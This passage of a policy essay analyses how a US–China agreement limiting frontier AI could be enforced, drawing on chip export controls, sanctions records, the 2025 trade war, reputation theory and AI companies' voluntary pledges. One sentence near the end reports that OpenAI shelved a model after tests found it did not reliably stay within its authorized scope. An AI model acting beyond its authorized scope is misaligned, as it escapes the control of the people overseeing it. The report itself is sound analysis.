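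The explanation that Chinese chips are good enough has the least evidence behind it. Epoch reports that Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the processing power of an Nvidia H100, and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

Chinese companies most likely wanted the chips, while their government valued them less. That matters for conditional supply because the government would decide whether to violate an agreement. It also suggests why a determined major power might refuse a good offer. Every H200 in a Chinese data centre would have given Washington something to withhold later, and Beijing had seen Washington withhold the H20 within little more than a year of its launch. Still, the United States offered a two-year-old chip with many conditions, and China might have responded differently to an offer of the newest chips or EUV machines.

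### Chips as a bargaining item in trade talks

The United States has repeatedly eased its chip controls in return for something, but never for restraint on AI. When it allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. The following month, Washington asked Nvidia for a share of the revenue. It asked for a tariff on the H200. In September 2025, it extended its blacklist to companies mostly owned by firms already on the list. It suspended that change for a year in November, after a Trump–Xi meeting at which China agreed to suspend new limits on rare-earth exports.

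The H200 licences came closest to regulating conduct, but their conditions concern who gets and uses the chips. The Scale Act, which the House committee supports, would tie how many chips China may import to what its own factories can make. Under that rule, China could import more American chips by building a stronger chip industry, but not by limiting its AI development.

The record since 2022 shows that denying chips can hold a major power to a small share of the world's compute for several years, while prompting smuggling and a determined effort to do without the supplier. China could not have obtained chips during this period by accepting a training cap or inspections, so the record provides no evidence about whether it would have taken such an offer or kept its word afterwards.

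The trades have probably made such an offer harder to believe. China has seen the United States lift controls when China retaliated, and impose them when China had not changed what it was doing with AI. Chatham House adds that the reversals leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose help the United States needs to keep the controls in place, unable to plan.

The November rule repeated the pattern. The Commerce Department issued it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet Xi during what Tang called a fragile trade truce. The rule could have been a way to gain leverage before the summit, but Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, thinks the controversy over Huang forced the administration to act, VOA reported. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the rule violated understandings between the two countries, which he did not identify,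 and promised "necessary measures" in response.

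## Sanctions on a major power and its means of retaliation

A sanction is a penalty that one state imposes on another, usually by cutting off trade, finance or aid. Unlike a market-access rule, it requires a new decision each time, and the target can retaliate. China warned that it might do so when it promised "necessary measures" after the November chip rule.

### How often sanctions change conduct

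Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) compiled the best-known record of sanctions in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which covers 174 cases between 1914 and 2000, divided into 204 episodes. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so a modest contribution to a partly achieved goal was enough. By that standard, 34% of episodes succeeded. The rate was 51% for modest aims such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30% for weakening a rival's military or forcing another major policy change.

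Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, or 4% of all cases. He attributed 18 of the others to force, found no meaningful concession in eight, reclassified six as trade disputes and judged three impossible to settle. For example, Nigeria's blockade of the breakaway state of Biafra had counted as a success, although Biafra collapsed only after 200,000 Nigerian troops overran its last strongholds. Pape's test suits the question of what sanctions can do alone, but he did not look for missed successes among the 75 failures, so his recount could only lower the figure.

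These counts mostly leave out threats that work. If a government drops a plan because it expects sanctions, there may be nothing public to record. Suppose 100 governments consider a forbidden step and the prospect of sanctions stops 80. Of the 20 that go ahead, sanctions make five reverse. The recorded success rate would be 25%, although sanctions changed what 85 governments did.

Hufbauer and colleagues found 11 episodes in which sanctions were threatened but never imposed, and nine of them succeeded. In one, American and Canadian pressure in 1975 helped persuade South Korea to give up a plant for extracting plutonium. The threatened countries had warmer relations than average with the countries threatening them, so the same threats might be less effective between rivals.

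### When the target is a major power

In 80% of the 204 sanctions episodes that Hufbauer and colleagues list, the sanctioning side's economy was more than ten times the size of the target's. The American economy is less than twice the size of China's. In 62 of the episodes, the sanctions had the most ambitious aims, which were to impair a state's military potential or change its major policies. Only 17 of those 62 (8% of all 204 episodes) targeted the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Germany, Japan or China.

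Five of the 17 count as successes, but three were the blockades of Germany and Japan in the world wars, where military force decided the outcome. The other two are the Arab oil embargo of 1973 against the United States and China's pressure on France in the early 1990s to stop selling arms to Taiwan. Pape counts the oil embargo as a failure because the United States did not change its policy towards Israel. France did give way, but over arms exports it could do without. In this record, major powers almost never gave up something they considered vital because of sanctions alone.

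Sanctions are also slow. Hufbauer's 2014 update, *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, found that successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.5 years, while a breakout in Gan's baseline takes at most 12 months. The update also found that unilateral US sanctions succeeded in 10 of 19 cases before 1970 and in 11 of 54 since.

A penalty that hurts a major power can provoke it to fight. In the summer of 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off most of its oil to stop Japanese expansion in Asia. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, partly because its leaders wanted to seize other oil supplies before their reserves ran out.

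### Russia since 2022

Western governments threatened Russia with severe sanctions, but it still invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They then froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, barred sales of advanced chips, and cut several large banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments. In April 2022, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by less than 2%, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years as the government spent heavily on the war and sold its oil to India and China.

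Russia retaliated by cutting most of its pipeline gas to Europe. Gas prices reached records in August 2022, and European governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and companies from the high prices. They kept the sanctions, but phased in bans on Russian oil over months and left much of the gas trade unsanctioned.

Sanctions made the war more expensive for Russia, which had to sell oil at a discount and pay more for smuggled parts, but they did not change its decision to fight. The Associated Press article *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reported that the war was still on the agenda when the three leaders met on 19 November 2026.

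China's refusal to join the sanctions on Russia greatly limited their effect. American officials estimated that about 90% of the microelectronics Russia imported in 2023 came from China. After the United States threatened in December 2023 to punish foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry, some Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments. Trade between Russia and China still reached a record in 2024. If China itself were sanctioned, it would not need such a partner for many goods because it already makes them.

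### Iran and North Korea

Sanctions came closest to working in Iran. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks. The US Treasury also told foreign companies they could do business in American markets or in Iran, but not both, as Eric Lorber explained in a response to Hufbauer's essay. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. In July 2015, in return for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, to give up about 98% of its enriched stockpile and to admit more inspectors. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) treats this as a success. A year before the deal, Hufbauer had called the same sanctions a marginal failure.

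The United States had also reduced its demand. For years it had insisted that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, while Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. The agreement let Iran keep some of them.

Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. He restored the sanctions and made more demands, including an end to all enrichment. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, and that month Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran was under severe economic pressure both when it accepted the limits and when it abandoned them, but compliance brought relief only in the first case.

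North Korea shows how much economic damage a government can withstand. After its 2017 missile and nuclear tests, the UN Security Council banned most of its exports, which fell by more than 80% the next year. In February 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the country's main nuclear complex if the UN lifted most of its sanctions. Trump refused, and North Korea kept building weapons. Hufbauer and colleagues had already given the sanctions that began in 2002 their lowest score, although the sanctioning countries had a combined economy more than 1,000 times the size of North Korea's and accounted for nearly all of its trade.

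Enforcement of UN sanctions on North Korea weakened once the major powers fell out. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions in May 2022, and in 2024 Russia ended the mandate of the UN experts who monitored the existing ones. An AI agreement that relied on the Security Council to punish third countries would need the United States, China and Russia to agree on each case for as long as the agreement lasted.

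### Weaponized interdependence

The financial measures against Iran worked through a network that Iran could not easily leave. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how such networks give some states power over others. Global networks for money, data and components tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist finance. A decade later, American pressure helped cut Iran off from SWIFT.

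Watching a hub would help to enforce an AI agreement by raising the chance of detecting a violation, and controlling access to the hub would help by raising the loss that a violator can expect. American controls on rented chips already use both methods.

Sanctions are limited because the target may also hold a chokepoint. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student essay, uses the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for successful pressure. The punisher must need the trade less than the target does, the target must be unable to buy elsewhere at a similar price, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. The essay argues that American tariffs and export controls against China have met none of these conditions.

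Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, are China's best-known chokepoint. China mines about 70% of the world's supply and does about 90% of the refining and magnet-making. In 2024 the United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals, compared with about $440 billion of goods from China in total. But carmakers need the magnets to finish vehicles, arms manufacturers need them for many missiles and aircraft, and new refineries take years to build. In 2025 this small trade gave China more bargaining power than most of its other exports to the United States.

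### The trade war of 2025

| Date in 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February and 4 March | Added two tariffs of 10% on Chinese goods | Taxed American energy and farm goods; required export licences for tungsten and four other metals |
| 2–11 April | Raised the added tariffs to 145% | Raised its own to 125%; required licences for seven rare earths and magnets made with them |
| 12 May, Geneva | Cut the added tariffs to 30% | Cut its own to 10%; promised to lift its other retaliation |
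| Late May | Halted sales of chip-design software and some jet-engine technology | Continued to issue rare-earth licences slowly |
| 10 June, London | Agreed to lift the May restrictions, and did so by early July | Agreed to speed up the licences |
| 29 September | Extended its export blacklist to companies mostly owned by listed firms | |
| 9–10 October | Threatened another 100% tariff from 1 November | Announced controls on five more rare earths, and on foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese ones |
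| 30 October, Busan | Halved one of the tariffs, from 20% to 10%; suspended the blacklist extension for a year | Suspended the October controls for a year; promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028 |

The licences China required from April cut its magnet exports within weeks. Exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked parts. At talks in London, American officials traded away some export controls, which they had long insisted were a security matter and not for bargaining. As part of the same bargain, the US agreed in July to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again.

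China also made concessions. The 145% tariff would have stopped most of its sales to its largest single-country customer, and its aircraft maker depended on American engine parts. It withdrew most of its tariffs, promised to buy soybeans and suspended the October controls, its most ambitious attempt to regulate trade between other countries. But it kept the April licence requirements, so it can slow supply again without announcing new controls.

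The bargaining led both governments to make concessions on tariffs, licences and individual products, but it didn't change their underlying policies. The United States still denies China its best chips, and China still aims to do without them. Each side gave way mainly where the other could harm it faster than it could find a substitute.

### What followed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their meetings in May and September produced a Board of Trade, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The board first met on 13 November, by video.

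By then China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026. It had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and its rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. China's account of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in the same report, thought Beijing's goal had been "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

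The November chip rule tested the truce. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. One obvious option was to reinstate its ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. China had imposed the ban in December 2024, a day after an earlier round of American chip controls. It suspended the ban as part of the truce, and the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the paper that Beijing had to hold off on reimposing rare-earth controls because they would destroy the truce, and that it needed to negotiate intensively with the friendlier members of Trump's team before he and Xi were due to meet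 again in Miami in December.

### What mutual dependence does to an AI agreement

The truce survived its first year because each government had a penalty ready and reason to fear the other's. An AI agreement could work the same way. The United States might suspend some chip controls, and China some mineral controls, as long as inspections of both countries' data centres went ahead. Either side could restore its controls without asking a court or an international body.

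But the same fear can stop a government from punishing a violation. Suppose that breaking off trade would cost the United States and China 30 each and have a one-in-three chance of making a violator give up its gain, close to the average success rate in Hufbauer's record. The wronged country comes out ahead by breaking off trade only if the violation harms it by more than 90. A violator certain to be punished still comes out ahead if its gain exceeds 45. The threat can therefore be believable and also deter a violation only when the harm to one side is more than twice the gain to the other. That condition is never met in a race for advantage, where one side's gain is roughly the other's loss.

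A chokepoint reduces the cost of punishment to the punisher. If withholding one product costs the punisher 5 and the target 30, with the same chance of success, the punisher gains by acting once the harm exceeds 15. The threat then deters violations where the target's gain and the punisher's harm are both between 15 and 45. If the target retaliates with its own chokepoint and raises the punisher's cost back to 30, that range disappears. The calculation leaves out the punisher's wish to be believed next time, which might lead it to act at a loss.

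The speed of sanctions matters as much as the damage they do. In the earlier illustration of a chip embargo, the target's stock of compute took about 17 months to fall to half of what it would otherwise have been. A shortage of magnets closed factories in less than two months. If the United States cut off chips to punish a Chinese breakout, its car plants could be idle long before the embargo slowed China's AI research. If China withheld magnets to punish an American breakout, it would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers sooner than AI laboratories, though those industries might press Washington to end the breakout.

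Mutual dependence can also fail to restrain a government. Washington issued the November rule while China still held its mineral controls in reserve, apparently because a scandal at Nvidia made inaction politically damaging at home. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who saw shifting politics in Washington as another threat to the détente.

The restraint may also be temporary. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. China is spending heavily to replace American chips. As each side becomes less dependent on the other's exports, it risks less by punishing violations or by committing them.

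The China Focus essay argues that shared danger can make governments comply where trade pressure cannot, because neither government gains from an AI disaster in the other's country. It concludes that a channel for reporting accidents would enforce itself. This is plausible, since hiding an accident helps nobody for long. The argument doesn't extend to a cap on training, because a government might think exceeding the cap was safe enough and still want the lead.

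### Who keeps trade commitments

An agreement built on suspended penalties also assumes that both sides will honour the exchange. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would not, claiming that it has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations. They predict that it would do the same with AI while American courts held American companies to the rules. They recommend denying China chips and tools without asking for its cooperation.

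China has failed to meet some trade obligations and been slow to meet others. In January 2020, it signed a deal promising to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. It bought none of the extra and less than 60% of the total it had promised, though the pandemic explains part of the shortfall. In 2012, the WTO ruled that China had discriminated against foreign payment companies, but China did not let one process payments in renminbi until 2020.

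China has also complied when a ruling was specific. After it lost a WTO case over its rare-earth export quotas in 2014, it abolished them the next year. The licences it introduced in April 2025 restored control over exports by a different legal route, justified on national security grounds. China's compliance is therefore better described as selective than consistent, which suggests that an AI agreement with China should specify measurable acts and cover the obvious substitutes for them.

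The American record suggests that the United States, like China, might break an AI agreement. The United States left the Iran deal while Iran was complying. In March 2025 Trump put 25% tariffs on many goods from Canada and Mexico, despite a free-trade agreement he had signed. Sixteen days after the Geneva truce, American companies were receiving orders to stop selling chip-design software to China. American courts can enforce a treaty against companies, as Dodge and Hochberg argue, but they have much less power over a president who decides to withdraw from one.

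The United States and China tend to break commitments in different ways, so an agreement would need different safeguards for each. Inspectors could look for the quiet evasion that Dodge and Hochberg expect from China, but they would not help if the United States announced its withdrawal. For that, the agreement would need a notice period long enough for China to restart its own programme before the limits ended.

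## Reputation as a reason to comply

A state's reputation is other governments' estimate of how reliably it keeps its commitments. The United States and China have both broken trade commitments, giving them reason to distrust each other and third countries some reason to distrust both. If losing trust did a state enough harm, fear of that harm could help make it comply with an AI agreement without tariffs, embargoes or a resumed race.

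Reputation is easy to confuse with reciprocity, which is the injured party's own response, and with shame, which is the discomfort a government feels when others condemn it. Shame could change a government's conduct even if it lost no future agreements because of the condemnation.

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, suggest a way to tell lost trust from coercion. A government that has stopped trusting a violator cuts back cooperation where it has the most to lose from another breach, while a government that wants to force the violator to change cuts back where that will hurt the violator most. By this test, China was coercing the United States when it slowed exports of magnets in 2025. The difference matters because publicizing violations should improve compliance if states keep agreements to protect their reputations, but will add little if they mostly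 fear retaliation by the injured party, which often knows about the violation already.

### Guzman's case for reputation

Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that reputation would influence even governments that care only about their own interests. His argument has three premises:

- A breach lowers other governments' estimate of how reliable the state is.
- Governments that trust a state less concede less in return for its promises, so its future agreements cost it more.
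- The state's government foresees this cost and weighs it against the gain from the breach.

He claims only that reputation works at the margin. It can tip a close decision, but a large enough gain will outweigh it.

Reputational damage adds to the loss *L* that a violator expects in the deterrence condition. The need to agree on a response and give up trade weakens sanctions, but governments can trust a violator less without doing either. Once they detect a violation, this part of the penalty follows almost automatically.

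### What a breach tells other governments

Guzman himself limits the first premise, since a breach changes others' estimate only if it surprises them. Suppose other governments believe that a reliable state would give up as much as 10 to keep a promise, and an unreliable one as much as 4. What they learn from its conduct depends on how much the promise costs to keep:

| Cost of keeping the promise | What others expect | If the state keeps it | If the state breaks it |
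|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Either kind of state keeps it | They learn nothing | Reputation falls |
| 7 | Only a reliable state keeps it | Reputation rises | Reputation falls |
| 50 | Either kind of state breaks it | Reputation rises | They learn nothing |

In his example of the first row, Iceland and Lesotho sign a treaty promising not to invade each other, and neither would gain any trust by keeping it.

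The last row is the hard case for AI. If a government values a lasting lead at 200 and others know it, they will expect it to break a training cap and think no worse of it when it does. If Washington shared Dodge and Hochberg's view that China would cheat, China would have no reputation there to lose. But China has a separate reputation with each government, and others may judge it differently.

*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* describes another cost of breaking an agreement, one that doesn't depend on future treaties. After the Second World War, states showed restraint by binding themselves to security institutions, so a state that breaks a security commitment signals that it has abandoned that restraint and may be dangerous. The paper therefore expects reputation to matter in security, where governments care less about being left out of the next agreement. Finland and Sweden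 joined NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which fits the argument, although the invasion would have frightened them even if Russia had never promised to respect Ukraine's borders. A secret training run would be less visible than an invasion, but a rival might still see it as preparation for one.

### How far the distrust spreads

Downs and Jones doubt that breaking one agreement hurts a state in all its future agreements. They argue that a state has different reputations on different subjects and with different partners. After a breach, others should revise their estimate of the state's reliability only for agreements that are vulnerable to the same kinds of pressure and that the state values no more than the one it broke. A state will abandon an agreement it values little when complying becomes slightly more burdensome, which is weak evidence about whether it will keep agreements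 it values highly.

For example, the United States was at one point behind on its UN dues but paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organization cared about the bills owed to their own organization. NATO's members also fought together against Yugoslavia while the United States and the European Union were in a trade dispute over bananas.

For AI, this means a modest first agreement would be a poor test of whether a country would keep a larger one. If the United States reported AI accidents faithfully for five years, Beijing would learn little about whether it would honour a training cap, which would require giving up far more. A failure to report an accident would also reveal little about whether it would keep the cap. Breaking the cap would damage its reputation more widely, because others would then doubt every less demanding AI promise that the same race could lead it to break.

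Guzman replies that separate reputations can strengthen compliance in the areas a state cares about. If a state's reputation in trade depends only on its trade record, each trade violation damages that reputation more. This would help an AI agreement if the United States and China expected to need many more AI agreements after it. A government that expected to win the AI race outright would not expect to need them.

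Downs and Jones also find that reputation protects powerful states best. If Washington cut off a small country's access to American AI models, Germany would have little reason to worry, because it would assume that Washington values Germany more. Other small countries would have reason to worry, but they have the least to offer Washington in a future agreement.

The usual penalty for a bad reputation, exclusion from future agreements, makes little sense when an agreement protects everyone. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, points out that shutting a country out of the next climate treaty because it broke the last one would harm the climate more than the breach did. She expected the members of the Kyoto Protocol to keep violators in, perhaps with easier terms. Her view fits the case of Canada, which announced in 2011 that it was leaving the protocol, with emissions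 far above its target, and four years later helped negotiate the Paris Agreement. The same would hold for a cap on frontier AI. If China broke the cap, the United States would want China, more than any other country, to join the replacement agreement.

### Costs that fall on the next government

Brewster objects mainly to the last premise, because the reputation belongs to the state, but a government that may soon leave office decides whether to comply. Suppose a state gains 30 at once from a breach, then loses 10 a year for ten years through worse agreements. At a 5% discount rate, that loss is worth about 77. A government with two years left will bear only 19 of it, so it will break the agreement. Trump's term has a little over two years to run.

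Xi faces no term limit, so he may care about a longer future. Brewster warns against assuming that leaders who last a long time expected to. For example, Gerhard Schröder governed Germany from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators expected him to lose in 2002. A dictator facing a crisis at home may expect to last only months.

A new government can also repair a reputation damaged by a breach, which makes the breach less harmful to the country. How easily it can do so depends on whom others blame. Brewster's example is the detentions at Guantánamo Bay under George W. Bush. If foreign governments blamed his administration, the next one could restore trust fairly easily. If they blamed the voters, restoring it would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents wide discretion abroad, repair might be impossible in the short term. A president would then also have little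 reason to protect the country's reputation, since one president's conduct would barely change it.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, when the other members let it back in without a penalty, as Brewster would predict. It left again in January 2026. After this second departure, a government negotiating with Washington has more reason to blame the American system than to blame any single president, and should expect an AI agreement with the United States to last about as long as the administration that signed it.

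### What happens to governments that default

Sovereign debt offers the best evidence on whether reputation makes governments keep agreements, because foreign lenders have few ways to force a government to repay. *Reputation and International Cooperation* (Michael Tomz, 2007) examines three centuries of lending and argues that investors are wary of first-time borrowers, ease their terms as a borrower builds a record of repayment, and revise their opinion mainly when a government does something they didn't expect.

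The Great Depression tested whether governments repay their debts to protect their reputations. Nearly every government in Latin America stopped paying its foreign debts in full during the 1930s, but Argentina's national government kept paying. Many historians thought it did so because it feared losing the British market for its beef. Tomz replies that Argentina also paid its American bondholders, whose government had much less hold over Argentine trade. He finds three rival explanations for repayment (gunboats, trade sanctions and joint retaliation by creditors) weaker than reputation. Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier dispute this for the decades before 1914 in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (2010). In that period, foreign creditors took control of some defaulters' revenues, and those countries' borrowing costs fell sharply afterwards.

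*Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) found that countries that defaulted went a median of nine months without new credit, and about two-thirds borrowed again within a year. It used World Bank records of 54,881 loans and bonds from private foreign lenders to 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. Earlier studies had found that defaulters typically lost access to credit for three to seven years, but they used national totals, which hide new loans whenever repayments to old lenders exceed them.

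Default was still expensive. More than half of a defaulter's private lenders never returned, and the country came to depend more on lenders that specialize in distressed governments. New credit fell by 53% on average, with the decline peaking at around 90% in the fourth year, and recovery took more than a decade. These are estimates of the effect of default itself, based on comparisons across countries and periods, but it is hard to separate that effect completely from the other effects of a debt crisis. The timing supports Brewster, since credit fell most when the government that defaulted may already have left office.

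A state that broke an AI agreement would probably still have partners, but fewer of them, like a state that defaulted on its debt. But reputation is a stronger reason to repay debt than to comply with an AI agreement. Everyone can see a missed payment, while a violation of a training cap may stay hidden. A lender can protect itself by not lending, but the other parties to an AI agreement need the violator's restraint. A borrower also needs the lender's money, whereas a major power with its own AI industry may not need much from the other parties.

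### Promises that states would have kept anyway

Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) examines whether concern for reputation leads governments to keep monetary commitments. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its charter, which forbids them to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, or to run several exchange rates at once, without the fund's approval. Simmons followed more than a hundred countries over about three decades. Governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she controlled for their economic circumstances. They also complied more when neighbouring countries did, which she took to mean that they feared losing business to more reliable neighbours. Pressure from the IMF explained little of their compliance.

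But countries choose whether to accept the article, so those that accept it may leave payments free more often even if it changes no country's policy. Suppose that 60 of 100 countries would leave payments free whether or not they accepted the article, and the other 40 would restrict them. If 50 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 accept it, 83% of the countries that accept will leave payments free, compared with 25% of the rest.

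In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein re-examined the same commitment with a statistical model that allowed for countries' unobserved reasons for accepting it. She concluded that the promise itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, that her model rested on strong assumptions. They compared countries that had accepted the article with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect. This matching can only use measured characteristics, so it doesn't fully answer von Stein's objection.

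In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (2009), Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren studied countries whose governments had moved to the left or right since accepting Article VIII, so that the current government might not have made the promise. The commitment still kept many of them from restricting payments. This is the best evidence against Brewster, because it shows governments keeping promises they inherited. The stakes were moderate, though. Governments can usually manage without payment restrictions, whereas a government can't win an AI race while keeping a strict cap.

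### When nobody can check compliance

Hidden conduct makes a reputation harder to build as well as harder to lose. Suppose other governments think a state is equally likely to be keeping an AI agreement or secretly breaking it. If monitors who would catch 90% of breaches find nothing, those governments should raise their estimate that the state is complying from 50% to 91%. If the monitors would catch only 30%, the estimate rises to 59%, and it takes four clean rounds to reach 81%. With no monitoring, it stays at 50% however long the agreement lasts. Because the November understanding on military decisions has no monitoring, neither government can earn trust by keeping it, so neither gains a reputation that it would later want to protect.

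Accusations are also less damaging when monitoring is poor. If a state is equally likely to breach or comply, and monitors catch 30% of breaches but wrongly accuse compliant states 10% of the time, an accused state has a 25% chance of being innocent. An accuser may also withhold its evidence to protect its intelligence sources, leaving third countries to decide which government to believe.

If a breach becomes public because the violator has started to use what it built, the violator may no longer need other states' trust. Even early discovery may change little. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating its arms limits in the years before the Second World War, but lacked the political will to enforce them. Germany kept rearming despite its poor reputation for compliance.

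### Whether customers would leave a distrusted supplier

A country that lost third countries' trust might see its AI companies lose sales there. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models gave American allies a reason to look for a second supplier. In November, IANS, an Indian news agency, reported on an analysis that raised the possibility that governments would reconsider their dependence on American AI platforms after a major disruption. This is a forecast, and similar ones have proved wrong.

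In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from American internet companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted that American cloud providers could lose $22–35 billion over three years as foreign customers left. But Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016. It might have risen faster without the revelations, but customers who distrusted the American government mostly kept buying.

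Distrust hurt Huawei more. In 2020 Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It acted partly because American chip controls had made Huawei's future supplies uncertain. Britain could buy from Ericsson or Nokia instead, but many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia kept buying Huawei's cheaper equipment.

A simple calculation shows why customers tend to stay with the leading supplier. Suppose the leading AI model is worth 5 units a year more to a country than the best alternative, and losing it suddenly would cost the country 20 units. The country would switch only if it put the yearly chance of a cut-off above 25%. Suppose it could also keep a second supplier ready for 1 unit a year, which would reduce the cost of a cut-off to 5. That would be worthwhile once the chance passed about 7%, so a country would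 arrange a backup at a much lower level of distrust than it would need to switch.

A breach of a training cap might not cause even this much distrust. Customers worry about losing access or being spied on, and a government can exceed a training cap without cutting them off or spying on them. The breach might also give the violator a better model to sell.

### Promises by AI companies

AI companies have also made promises that nobody can enforce, but customers, employees and governments can judge the companies by whether they keep them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A new version of its policy, effective on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.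 *The end of voluntary pauses*, in Transformer, discusses the wider implications of the change.

Anthropic did not visibly lose customers over the change. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that the company's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Sales might have grown as much without the change, since customers were paying for the models and most had no stake in the pledge. Concern for its reputation may have led the company to publish the new policy instead of quietly ignoring the old one. But that concern did not preserve the pledge once competition had made the pledge a commercial disadvantage.

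In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. This pledge is easier to check than a promise to pause in future circumstances, because the evaluators either have access or don't. That same month, OpenAI shelved a planned model after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. This was OpenAI's biggest sacrifice of the month, and it did not depend on a pledge.

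OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page document commits them to internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. Trump called it morally binding, but IANS reported that it creates no enforceable federal requirements. Some promises require little change. OpenAI, for example, has had a board committee on safety since 2024. Keeping those promises will be weak evidence of whether a signatory would accept a limit that hurt its business. Outsiders could learn more from the audits if the companies published the results.

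*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the public evidence that they had kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for securing models against theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have protected their models without saying so, because the study could count only what companies had disclosed. Outsiders judging the companies' reputations would have been limited to the same evidence.

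## Coalitions of enforcers, and how to enforce against the United States or China

Trade penalties, chip embargoes and lost trust hurt a violator more when many states act together. But punishment helps every state the violation threatens, whether or not that state takes part, so each would rather leave the punishing to the others. This free riding matters most when the violator is the United States or China, because punishing either is expensive.

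### Why enforcers hold back

Suppose a violation harms each of 20 states by 10. Joining an embargo costs a state 2 and raises the chance that the violator backs down by 4 percentage points. If all 20 join, the chance is 80%, and each state gains 8 for a cost of 2. But a state's own decision to join gains it only 0.4 (4% of 10), which is less than the cost, so it stays out whatever the others do.

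A treaty that takes effect only once enough states have joined, as the Montreal Protocol did, makes early signatures count for more. In the example, six is the smallest group that comes out ahead, with each member receiving 2.4. A treaty that needed six members might therefore get only six, and the other 14 states would receive the same 2.4 without contributing. If the treaty needed all 20, every signature would be decisive, but a state could still refuse and leave the other 19 to go ahead without it, since they would be better off doing so. Penalizing states that stay out works better, because any penalty above 1.6 would leave them better off joining.

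An embargo also rewards sellers who ignore it, because the goods become scarcer in the target country and their price rises as other sellers leave.

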